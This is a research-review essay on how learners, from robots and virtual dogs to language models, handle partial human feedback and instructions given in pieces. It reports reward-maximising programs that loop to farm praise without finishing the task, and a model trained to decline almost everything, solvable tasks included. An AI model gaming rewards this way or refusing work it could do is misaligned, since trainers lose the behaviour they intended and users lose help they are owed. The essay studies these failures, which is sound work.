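A machine that learns from people can use the same cue. The owner of the grocery bag pushed one robot arm, and then her telephone rang. The call may explain why she didn't push again, so a robot that hears the ring should conclude less about her wishes from the missing push. With the numbers from the toy, a robot that is certain she finished would assign a 95% probability to "nothing more to show", and one that is certain she was cut short would assign 67%. If the robot thinks an interruption is as likely as not, the chance that a teacher with two functions to show would show only the squeak is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275, and the probability of "nothing more to show" is 78%. The discovery groups suggest that the robot should also treat approval of something it did by itself as weaker evidence about the alternatives than a demonstration the person chose.

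The comparison is limited because learning how a toy works differs from learning what a person wants. A child who suspects that a toy has another function can press things until something lights up. A robot can find out whether its owner minds a squashed bag only by seeing her reaction or asking her. Shneidman and colleagues also point out that a child who plays only with the beeper may believe that the toy does nothing else, that beeping is the best game, or that she is not supposed to touch the rest. These beliefs lead to the same play, but the differences between their equivalents would matter to a robot. An owner who never mentions the laptop may be indifferent to it, or may want the robot to keep the present distance from it.

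More importantly, the interrupted adult never told the children that she had more to show or would come back to show it. She gave a reason for stopping and then invited the child to work the toy out alone. Someone who tells a machine "I'll do the rest tomorrow" gives stronger evidence that something is missing, but also a reason to wait for it. A child who heard that might well expect three more functions and leave the toy alone until the next lesson. If an experimenter counted only the actions she tried, she would look like a child who believes the lesson is complete. To tell the two apart, the experimenter could ask each child, before handing over the toy, how many things it can do.

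## Praise and complaints given along the way

Unlike the adult in the museum, who chose what to show the child, someone who teaches by praise and criticism can only react to what the learner does, and early on most of that is unfinished. She praises a step in the right direction, hoping the next will follow, and plans to stop praising that step once the learner takes it reliably. Her praise is partial, because it approves one step of a longer behaviour, and temporary. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, usually assumes that reward is neither.

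Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people's feedback would suit such a program. They asked 39 people recruited online to help train virtual dogs to walk home without trampling a garden. The yard was a grid of nine squares. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a door in the top right corner, and the other four squares were garden. Participants watched 24 single steps, each by a different dog, which together covered every possible move. After each step they set a slider between a mild electric shock (−1) and a few treats (+1), with scolding at −0.5, doing nothing at 0 and praise at +0.5.

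### A dog that has no reason to go home

Suppose an owner praises steps towards the door and steps out of the garden, and scolds any other step that ends in the garden. A dog could then take this walk:

| Step | Where the dog goes | Feedback | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Along the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up | Along the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Right | Along the path | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Down | Into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
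| Down | Further into the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left | Out of the garden, back to the start | +0.5 | 1.0 |

The dog is back where it started with a net reward of 1, and it can go round again. Walking straight home earns it praise three times and perhaps treats at the door, for a total of 2.5, and ends the game. With ten steps available, a dog that wants as much reward as possible should go round once before going home, for a total of 3.5. With unlimited time and enough patience, it need never go home. The owner could prevent this by giving shocks instead of scoldings, which would reduce the loop's total to 0, or by rewarding the dog only at the door.

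Few people did either. On average, participants' own feedback made this loop worth +1.20, and it was positive for 36 of the 39. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), a longer article that includes these data, addresses the objection that participants might not have thought of the slider as a scale that adds up. Asked what the dogs would prefer, 35 people said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. Using these judgements for loops that included punishment, the researchers again found that 36 of the 39 had created at least one profitable loop. They also calculated the best behaviour for a learner that values a reward 1% less for each step it has to wait, and with 38 people's feedback, that behaviour was to go in circles.

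About as many people created loops when they could give only physical rewards and punishments (36 of 40) as when they could give only words (35 of 40). People seem to have used even biscuits and shocks as messages about the dog's behaviour, but their messages varied. In the original group, 15 mostly praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, while 16 praised almost any step onto the path, including steps away from the door.

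### Praise fades, but slowly

Perhaps people reward single steps generously because they expect to cut back later. To test this, the researchers had 37 people train one dog over eight game days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever the trainers did, behaved perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the loop on day eight. The loop was still worth +0.67 on average and was positive for 24 of the 37 people.

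In a longer version with 41 people, the dog had seven perfect days before the loop, and the loop's value fell to +0.19, too small to distinguish from zero. Praise for the steps before the door fell by about 0.05 a day but was still around 0.43 on the day of the loop. At that rate, it would have taken about nine more days to reach zero. People taper their praise, but a reward-maximising learner would have plenty of time to exploit it.

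The last experiments used programs that actually learned. Across three versions, 540 people each trained a virtual dog or child for ten game days. Some programs maximised reward. Others used Bayes' rule to infer which behaviour the person wanted, treating praise as a sign that a step was correct. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but had much more success getting the inferring programs to finish the walk. The reward-maximisers tended to go back and forth collecting praise, and people did not praise them less in response. A simulated teacher that rewarded only arrival at the door and punished wrong moves could train every program, so the task itself was not too hard. Programs that were better at maximising reward were generally harder for people to train.

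The learners were imaginary and had no wishes, and participants gave up nothing by praising them. A dog owner with a limited supply of treats might notice the loop sooner.

### Better than usual

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that whether a correct step earns praise depends on who takes it. This contradicts another assumption built into the inferring programs. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. The researchers told them that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and it behaved accordingly for two rounds. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog made a detour, and a good dog took the shortest route around it.

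In the third round, every dog made the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, people's average reaction to the first step was +9.8 if the dog had been bad earlier, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. On average, people praised the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and criticized it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that a learner should interpret feedback as an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the learner usually does:

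A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward, by the trainer's standards, that the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions available there, weighted by how often the learner takes them. Suppose that crossing the green is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +6 for a dog that always crosses the green, but −4 for a dog that always takes the best route. If a dog chooses only between the best route and the detour, the advantage of the best route falls from +2 when the dog takes it half the time to +0.4 when it takes it 90% of the time and 0 when it always takes it, so praise that follows this formula fades as the dog learns.

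The experiment supports the general idea better than it supports the exact formula. Under the formula, a dog that has always made the detour should get a reaction of 0 for making it again, but people gave such dogs −18.3. They may have been punishing the failure to improve. The instructions also drew their attention to the dog's past, which people might think about less in ordinary training.

The resulting algorithm is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. After each reaction f, it changes the learner's adjustable numbers θ by

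Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes action a in situation s, ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which changing θ raises that probability fastest, and α is the learning rate. Dividing by the probability makes up for the fact that the learner tries its favourite actions more often. Take a simple learner that chooses between two actions with equal probability and has one adjustable preference for each. With α = 1, praise worth +1 raises the probability of the praised action from 50% to 73%, and the same praise again raises it to 82%. Silence means f = 0 and changes nothing, so the trainer can stop praising without undoing the lesson.

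This removes the incentive to circle through the garden. COACH doesn't add up future praise, so a scolding for stepping into the garden makes that step less likely even if praise would follow later. COACH would help less with feedback from the 16 people who praised steps in both directions along the path, because it would strengthen the backward steps too.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER, an earlier method that treats each reaction as a sample of an action's fixed value. With TAMER, they rewarded a small wheeled robot many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once more for this, it drove off. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so TAMER had lowered its estimate of the value of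 staying still below that of driving forward. A trainer who was tapering her praise would unintentionally have the same effect. COACH learned five behaviours on the robot, each in under two minutes, although the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how it worked.

COACH is sure to settle on a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals the advantage. To give such feedback, the trainer has to know what the learner usually does, which people seem able to judge. In the eight-day study by Ho and colleagues, participants' ratings of the dog's ability correlated at 0.95 with its true ability, though their ratings of its improvement correlated at only 0.44 with the true changes. The guarantee also depends on details of the algorithm. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues,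 2021) shows that COACH can perform poorly even with advantage feedback, and proves that a modified version converges.

### A complaint or the next part of the request

When a chat user replies to an answer, she may be pointing out a mistake, adding a request or changing the subject. A training program has to distinguish these cases.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled the messages in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. It counted a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased the request, pointed out an error with or without a correction, or asked for something missing from the answer, but did not count new requests. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages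 from WildChat, and classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. A manual check of a sample found that about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the answer. The two papers' results probably differ partly because *WildReward* looked for explicit judgements.

Researchers disagree on whether a request for more is positive or negative feedback. Liu and colleagues give the example "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step" and count the second half as negative, while Peng and colleagues count relevant follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction. The method for learning from past conversations described earlier also had its model treat a user moving on to the next stage as positive feedback.

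It helps to ask whether a good answer to the first message could have satisfied the later one. If a user asks for a yes or no and gets a sentence, her complaint marks a fault, because the answer ignored her instruction. If she asks for a chart and later asks for labels on its axes, the missing labels are probably a fault too, since nearly anyone who wants a chart wants them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been excellent, and her second message adds to her request even if she words it as a correction.

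Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model decide whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to every user who asks the same question, and it decided that only 47.9% should. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these decisions. The test is imperfect for unfinished requests, because a user might have planned from the start to ask for something that everyone else also wants.

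### What a model learns from the reply

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns to answer the first message as though it had already seen the complaint. They used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write new answers for conversations in which users had given negative feedback. It wrote some answers from the original request alone and others with the user's reply as a guide. They then trained two small models on 20,000 answers of each type. MT-Bench consists of short questions written by researchers, while WildBench contains longer, more detailed requests from real users.

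| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with reply | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the reply helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the detailed requests. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that the models may have learned to look for unspoken wishes, which interferes when a user has already spelled out what she wants. The model would then be treating a complete request as unfinished, which is the opposite mistake to overfitting to a fragment.

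They also used a reward model, a program that scores answers, to compare the two types of new answer on LMSYS conversations. When given only the original request, it scored the answer guided by the reply higher 19% of the time. When it was given the reply too, that rose to 48%. Part of the problem, then, is that the guided answers answered a different question. But this doesn't explain why they still scored higher less than half the time when the reward model was given the reply.

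Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the judges are at fault. They made four faulty versions of each of 500 good answers, each with a different kind of error, and asked two models to improve these 2,000 versions with or without feedback that explained the error. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller. In 1,000 real cases, it raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. But when only the version written with feedback fixed a real user's problem, a strong language model acting as judge preferred that version just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

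Human checks agreed well with the automatic measure of whether a planted error had been fixed, but only weakly in the real cases, so the figures for real users are less certain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed feedback like the vegan request before they began, and they revised answers without training a model on them. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, since a complaint about a fault can help a model repair an answer even if a mixture of complaints and later wishes can be poor training material.

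A few misread reactions can make a reward model much worse. Peng and colleagues trained one on 186,000 reactions, after setting aside the remaining neutral ones and correcting 572 in which users had complained about a justified refusal. The model scored 90.4% on a test of whether it prefers responses that refuse harmful requests, but 28.5% when trained without those corrections, which affected about 0.3% of the data. Praise can also mislead, since Liu and colleagues found users who praised a model for going along with harmful requests.

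Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid labelling messages altogether. Their method shows the model the user's next message and checks how this changes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer it has already given:

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, o is the user's next message, y_i is the i-th token of the answer, and y_<i is the tokens before it. Training makes a token more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. As in COACH, the signal is a comparison with the model's usual behaviour, but here the model computes it from the user's words. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, and objects when the model replies with a sentence. Training then penalises the words after "YES".

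They trained four small models on about 50,000 such exchanges. The larger Qwen model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and it improved on the other tests too. The smaller Qwen model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding questions.

Kleine Buening and colleagues report that the method is robust to unrelated follow-up messages, which makes sense because a question about the capital of Peru should hardly change the probability of any word in a pasta recipe. A follow-up that states a new preference is harder to handle. Suppose the model gives "Parmesan" a probability of 0.4 in the original recipe and 0.04 once it knows that the user wants a vegan dish. A_i is then log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes Parmesan less likely for everyone who asks for pasta. Over many users, opposite preferences may largely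 cancel out, and a preference that most of them share may be a good reason to change the default. If the model is adapting to one person, the same update could be what she wants, provided that she is vegan herself and wasn't only cooking for a vegan guest.

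## Language models given a task in pieces

A user might ask for a pasta recipe and add in a second message that it should be vegan, though she could have said both at once. The model has to combine the two messages during the conversation, however a company later uses the exchange for training. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and revealing one piece per message.

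One of the instructions is a school maths problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. The researchers divided the problem into five pieces:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
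4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece the answer appears to be 3 hours, and nothing in the conversation hints that anything is missing.

### Three ways to give the same instruction

In the full condition, the model received the original instruction in one message. In the concatenated condition, it received the pieces as a list in one message. In the piecewise condition, it received one piece at a time and replied after each. If a model did well with the list but badly with separate messages, rewording the instruction into pieces had not caused the poor performance.

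Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It always began with the overall question, then chose whichever piece best followed the model's last reply and rephrased it conversationally. For example, if the model asked how fast Jay worked, the simulated user could reply with the piece that gave his speed. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out, so the piecewise condition allowed several attempts while the other conditions allowed one. Nobody told the model that the instruction was incomplete or that more would follow.

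Laban and colleagues prepared 600 instructions of six kinds and gave them to 15 models. They repeated each instruction ten times in each condition, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. Besides the average score, they calculated two measures from the repeated runs:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude estimates how well the model does on its good runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. On a pass-or-fail task, a pass scores 100 and a failure scores 0. A model that solves the snowball problem in six runs out of ten therefore has an average of 60, an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. Its aptitude would still be 100 if it solved the problem in only two runs out of ten.

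### Able to do the task, but not every time

Every model did worse on every kind of task when the instruction came in pieces. The average relative drop from the full condition was 39%, while the concatenated pieces kept about 95% of the full score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, shows the pattern:

| Task | Full | Concatenated | In pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
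| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Maths problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

(Captions and summaries receive graded marks instead of a pass or fail, so their scores are lower throughout.)

Across the 15 models, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. For the same instruction, good and bad runs were about 50 points apart on average. The models mostly kept their ability to do the tasks but no longer did them consistently. The aptitude figure slightly understates the decline, because a model could go from ten successes to two on a problem without losing any aptitude on it.

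Stronger models lost about the same share of their scores as weaker ones. The two that reason at length before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Turning off the randomness in how a model picks its words cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 in the full condition. In the piecewise condition, unreliability stayed at about 30, even when the researchers also turned off the simulated user's randomness. They suggest that a single different word early on can change the rest of the conversation.

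Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested each version on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became much less reliable when instructions came in just two pieces, and splitting them further made little difference. This counts against the idea that models simply forget things as a conversation gets longer, since a two-piece conversation contains little to forget.

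### Three hours, then five

In one of the conversation logs, Llama 3.1 8B had to work out the total calories in some pastries (the right answer was 85,000). It began by describing four pastries unrelated to the problem. It interpreted the real details correctly when they arrived, but it also kept updating the details it had made up. By the end it was no longer addressing the original question and gave a figure for the mini blueberry muffins alone.

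On the maths and programming tasks, the researchers could compare conversations by how early the model first offered a complete answer. (On the other four, models nearly always answered at the first message.)

| Point in the conversation of the first full answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

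All 15 models scored higher when they first answered in the last fifth of the conversation than in the first, though not all improved steadily. DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.4 in the fourth fifth and 50.2 in the last. Models may answer early more often on problems they misunderstand, so the table does not prove that answering early caused the failures. Ending the conversation after a correct answer could also exaggerate the trend. If the researchers measured timing against the messages actually exchanged, a correct first answer would always have counted as late.

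Other results suggest the same. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest model replies scored 10% to 50% higher than those with the longest, perhaps because long replies contain more guesses. Answers also got longer as the conversation went on. Even the correct programs were 27% longer in the piecewise condition than in the full one; the model may have built on its earlier attempts without removing what it no longer needed. When models summarised documents that arrived over eight messages, 20% of their citations were to documents from the last message, compared with 8% to documents from the second or third.

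In the snowball problem, this amounts to overfitting to a fragment. A model that answers "3 hours" after the fourth piece has assumed a melting rate of zero. It has treated partial feedback as complete, and what the user left out as settled. On its own, this mistake would be easy to correct, because the fifth piece contradicts the assumption and any learner that applied Bayes' rule would drop it at once. But the wrong answer stays in the conversation, and the model reads it again before every later reply. A model that does not distinguish its own guesses from the user's words will treat both as part of the request.

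Liu, Zhu and colleagues add in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that models often treat the user's next fragment as confirming their assumptions, which is again an inference from silence. A user who reads "3 hours" and replies with another detail instead of objecting seems to have accepted the approach so far. That would often be a fair conclusion about a real person, but the simulated user sends the next piece whether or not the model guessed right.

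They also defend the early guess. Training rewards models for being helpful, and most people prefer a provisional answer to a string of questions, so a model does well on average by assuming that each user wants what the typical user wants. This reasonably explains the first reply. They further argue that the conversation lacks the information needed to identify what the user wants, but that does not explain the last reply, because by then the model has every piece, and the concatenated condition shows that the pieces are enough.

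### When an early start does no harm

Laban and colleagues found one task on which splitting the input into pieces did not lower the models' scores. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to translate ten-sentence documents from German into English, two sentences per message. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 with the full document and 42.1 in pieces. GPT-4o scored 35.9 with the full document and 40.9 in pieces.

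The model could finish each pair of sentences when it arrived and did not need to revise it when the next pair came. In the snowball problem, however, the last piece changes the whole answer. This suggests that any learner with partial feedback can safely act on a piece straight away if nothing still to come could change that part of the work. The robot with the coffee could lower the cup after the first push, since both of the owner's possible wishes included a lower cup, but it could not safely settle on a path past the laptop.

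Translation follows the rule only approximately. The German word *Bank* can mean a bank or a bench, and a later sentence may show that the translator chose wrongly. One such error would barely change a BLEU score, and the researchers acknowledge that BLEU misses much of what connects the sentences in a document. They also tested only two models on the task. The rule requires the learner to know what kind of thing might still come. For example, someone who has never thought about snowballs melting will consider "3 hours" safe.

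### Repeating, holding back and forgetting

The simplest remedy is to repeat what the user has said. Laban and colleagues tried this on the four pass-or-fail tasks, either restating all the earlier messages once in a final message or restating them in every new message.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| In pieces | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In pieces, then one final restatement | 66.5 | 76.6 |
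| In pieces, restated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The final restatement recovered about half of what the models had lost, but someone has to know which message is the last. Restating everything each time avoids that problem, and it recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. The final restatement contains almost the same text as the concatenated list, yet GPT-4o scored 76.6 after it and 90.9 with the list alone. The main difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own replies, which suggests that the fault lies there.

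Liu, Zhu and colleagues put a second model between the user and the model doing the task. The second model rewrites the conversation as one complete request, following rules that another model derived from a few failed conversations paired with the full instructions. One rule was to take facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. Rewriting the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6 to 73.9. A tool that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised it only to 56.5, so remembering the pieces was not the main difficulty. The improvement from rewriting also undermines the claim that the information was missing, because the second model worked from the same conversation.

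A different approach is to train the model to wait. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, used reinforcement learning on whole conversations, starting with tasks split into two pieces and working up to five. In most conversations all the pieces arrived, and the model earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. In the others the researchers withheld some pieces, and the model earned 1 for declining to answer. Anything else earned 0.

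Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 62.6% as high when a task came in pieces as when the pieces were joined in one prompt, and it held back from answering 33.5% of unsolvable tasks. After training, these figures were 75.1% and 73.4%. The model trained only on maths and programming problems, but it also improved on database queries (from 46.1 to 63.2) and slightly on commands to other software (from 48.5 to 52.3).

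The proportion of incomplete conversations in training turned out to be delicate. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the results were:

| Training conversations with pieces withheld | Share of concatenated score kept | Unsolvable tasks it held back from |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

The model became more inclined to guess when only correct answers earned a reward. When half the conversations were incomplete, it learned to decline almost everything, including tasks it had all the information to solve. Guessing and declining are the two ways of misreading partial feedback, and changing one training setting in this experiment moved the model from the first to the second.

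A model that holds back only from unsolvable tasks can still answer too early, when the pieces it has so far form a solvable problem. The first three pieces of the snowball problem include no target number, so a model can detect that something is missing. The fourth piece makes the problem solvable, but it is still the wrong problem. Training a model to decline at that point means training it to decline questions that look complete, which may be partly why too much of this training makes a model decline everything.

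In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) target the model's own replies. They first took conversations that Qwen2.5-7B had completed, deleted its replies before the final answer, and had it answer again from the user's messages alone.

| Task | With its earlier replies | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to other software | 16.8% | 54.5% |
| Database queries | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| Maths problems | 60.2% | 78.0% |
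| Python functions | 74.4% | 79.9% |

The user's words were the same both times, so this is direct evidence that the model's earlier replies hurt its performance. The gain on Python functions was the least certain.

They then trained the model to reply as if it had not seen those replies. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the user's messages and a₁, a₂ and so on the model's replies. At a message before the last, the method compares two sets of probabilities for the next word:

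π(next word | u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, u_t)

π(next word | u₁, u₂, …, u_t)

Training moves the first towards the second. For the final answer, the comparison text also includes the complete instruction. In this method, called self-distillation, the model is in effect its own teacher, and the teacher has the advantage of a clean history. No one needs to mark the answers.

Self-distillation raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on tasks given in pieces from 52.8 to 66.1, or from 66.5% to 84.1% of its score when given the whole task at once, which barely changed. Ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers reached only 55.2. However, deleting the old replies had raised the average by about 16 points without any training, compared with about 13 for self-distillation. The two tests used different scoring, so the comparison is rough, but it raises the question of why anyone would keep the replies.

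One reason to keep a model's earlier replies is that users refer to them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that 36.4% of user messages in real conversations made sense on their own, and many of the others needed only the exchange just before. Keeping only that exchange, or cutting each earlier reply to one sentence, often preserved the quality of the answers with about an eighth of the text.

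Another reason is that old replies are sometimes useful. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" in 2,973 conversations across five models. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average. They rose by 22.3 points for commands to other software but fell by 13.3 for programming, perhaps because a partly correct program is worth building on. On the pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

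The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had produced worse results than the full instruction. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure overstates the harm done by particular replies, because a failed conversation may go better on a second attempt anyway. Of 219 replacements tested for one model, 57 did better than reruns that left the reply in place, 127 did the same and 35 did worse. There was also no simple way to tell which reply to replace, since a reply's distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference.

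### Models released since

The original 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. Liu, Zhu and colleagues repeated the four pass-or-fail tasks with newer models and revealed the pieces in a logical order, in case a jumbled order had lowered the earlier scores. GPT-5.2 fell from 91.1% with full instructions to 48.5% with instructions in pieces. (The 91.1% is the average of its four task scores, but the paper prints 92.7%.) DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, lost 33 points in the same test, fewer than either newer model.

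Li, Li and colleagues found smaller losses in September 2026, across all six tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-4o lost 19.3. These losses can't be compared directly with those of 2025, because the newer set-up is evidently easier: GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment. Within the newer study, Luna's loss is a little under a third smaller than GPT-4o's.

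The effect is weaker still when models answer factual questions. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, gave ten models questions that require several linked facts, one clue at a time. A clue might identify the creator of a programme as whoever voices a certain character. Without access to documents, the models scored 17% lower when given the clues one at a time than when given the full question. With a search system that looked up documents after each message, they scored 11.7% lower. Unreliability rose by 47%, while estimated aptitude hardly changed.

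Much of this loss comes from rewording the task rather than from waiting for the next piece. Handa and Azad also tested the clues joined into one message, and with search the rewording alone lowered scores by about 5.8 points on average, slightly more than the total loss of 5.1. Conversational wording led to worse searches, and the repeated searches in a longer conversation made up for a little of that. Without search, rewording accounted for 2.5 of the 4 points lost and separate messages for 1.5. They also scored each conversation by its best answer, not its last, which favours the piecewise condition and may understate the loss.

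The loss also varied between models. Luna, the most accurate of the ten, lost 5.4 points with search, while Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7, although its unreliability nearly doubled. So a model can keep almost all of its average score when a question comes in pieces, but the most accurate model may not.

Models have even more trouble when users revise a request. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), Zhang, Cao and colleagues built conversations in which later messages replace or withdraw earlier ones. Eight models gave fully correct solutions less often in these conversations than when they received the final version in one message. They did better when they also had the correct final version alongside the conversation, but still worse than when they received it alone, so working out what the user now wants is only part of the difficulty.

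The effect has therefore persisted beyond at least one generation of models, though its size depends heavily on the task. The newest models in these tests are ones such as Luna and Grok 4.5, so the results don't show how later models behave.

### A user who always finishes

All of the piecewise experiments use simulated users or scripted conversations. Laban and colleagues think their results probably underestimate the problem, because real users are vaguer, misunderstand things and give up. But the results could also overestimate it. A person who reads "3 hours" may well reply that the model has forgotten about the melting, whereas the simulated user supplies the next fact without saying what it corrects. Real users can also put several requirements into one message, and they don't give coding agents instructions one fact at a time. The two-piece experiment resolves the objection about the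 number of messages, but not the one about real users pointing out the model's mistakes.

The tasks are in English and have answers that a program or a set of reference texts can score. Someone else fixed every requirement before the conversation began, so none of the simulated users discovered what they wanted by reading a reply. For a person who does, an early attempt may be the most useful thing a model can offer, and a model that had learned to wait would not make one.

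Finally, the simulated user sends every piece unless the model solves the problem first. The model's task is to use all the pieces, and it never faces someone who stops after the fourth because she has nothing to add or forgot about the melting. Laban and colleagues cite a study in which people who had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat window conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. A model that refused to answer until it had every detail would never answer most of them.

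## How developers hand instructions to coding agents

Unlike the simulated users in those experiments, software developers can object, change course or stop, and many leave a record of what they do. They work with coding agents, which are language models that can read a project's files, edit them and run commands. Some use SpecStory, a tool that saves every chat as a file in the project's folder. If the project is public, anyone can read the chats.

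For *Programming by Chat* (2026), Tang, Xu and colleagues collected such files from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They kept chats from September 2024 to March 2026 with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two assistants that work inside a code editor. This gave them 74,998 messages by 899 developers in 11,579 sessions, or saved chats. No researcher chose the tasks or watched anyone work. But about two thirds of the projects had a single contributor, and nine in ten dated from 2025 or later, so the chats mostly show early adopters working alone on new projects.

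### New requests are rare

Tang and colleagues labelled each message by what the developer was doing with it, such as asking for a change or reporting a fault. Three researchers developed the labels over four rounds of reading messages and revising definitions, stopping when a round led to no changes. They ended up with 20 labels, and a message could have more than one. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then labelled the whole collection, using each message together with the developer's previous message and the assistant's latest reply.

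To check the model's labels, two researchers independently labelled 400 messages, 20 for each label. Their agreement averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they resolved their disagreements, 77% of the model's labels matched theirs, and the model found 85% of the labels they had assigned, both averaged over the 20 labels. With that much error, the model's labels can reliably distinguish 25% from 6%, but not 7% from 6%.

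Developers asked for something that did not exist yet in only 5.86% of messages. In 24.84%, they asked the assistant to modify existing code or work in progress, and in 7.21%, they redirected it when its output ran but was not what they meant. Since 43% of the redirections also included a request for a modification, about 29% of messages contained one or both. In another 24%, developers reported that something was broken.

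Opening messages differed from later ones:

| What the message does | Opening messages | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for something new | 15.89% | 4.03% |
| Supplies facts or files | 11.82% | 7.84% |
| Sets rules for the assistant | 7.46% | 5.90% |
| Redirects output that missed the intent | 0.73% | 8.40% |
| Tells the assistant to carry on | 1.73% | 6.24% |

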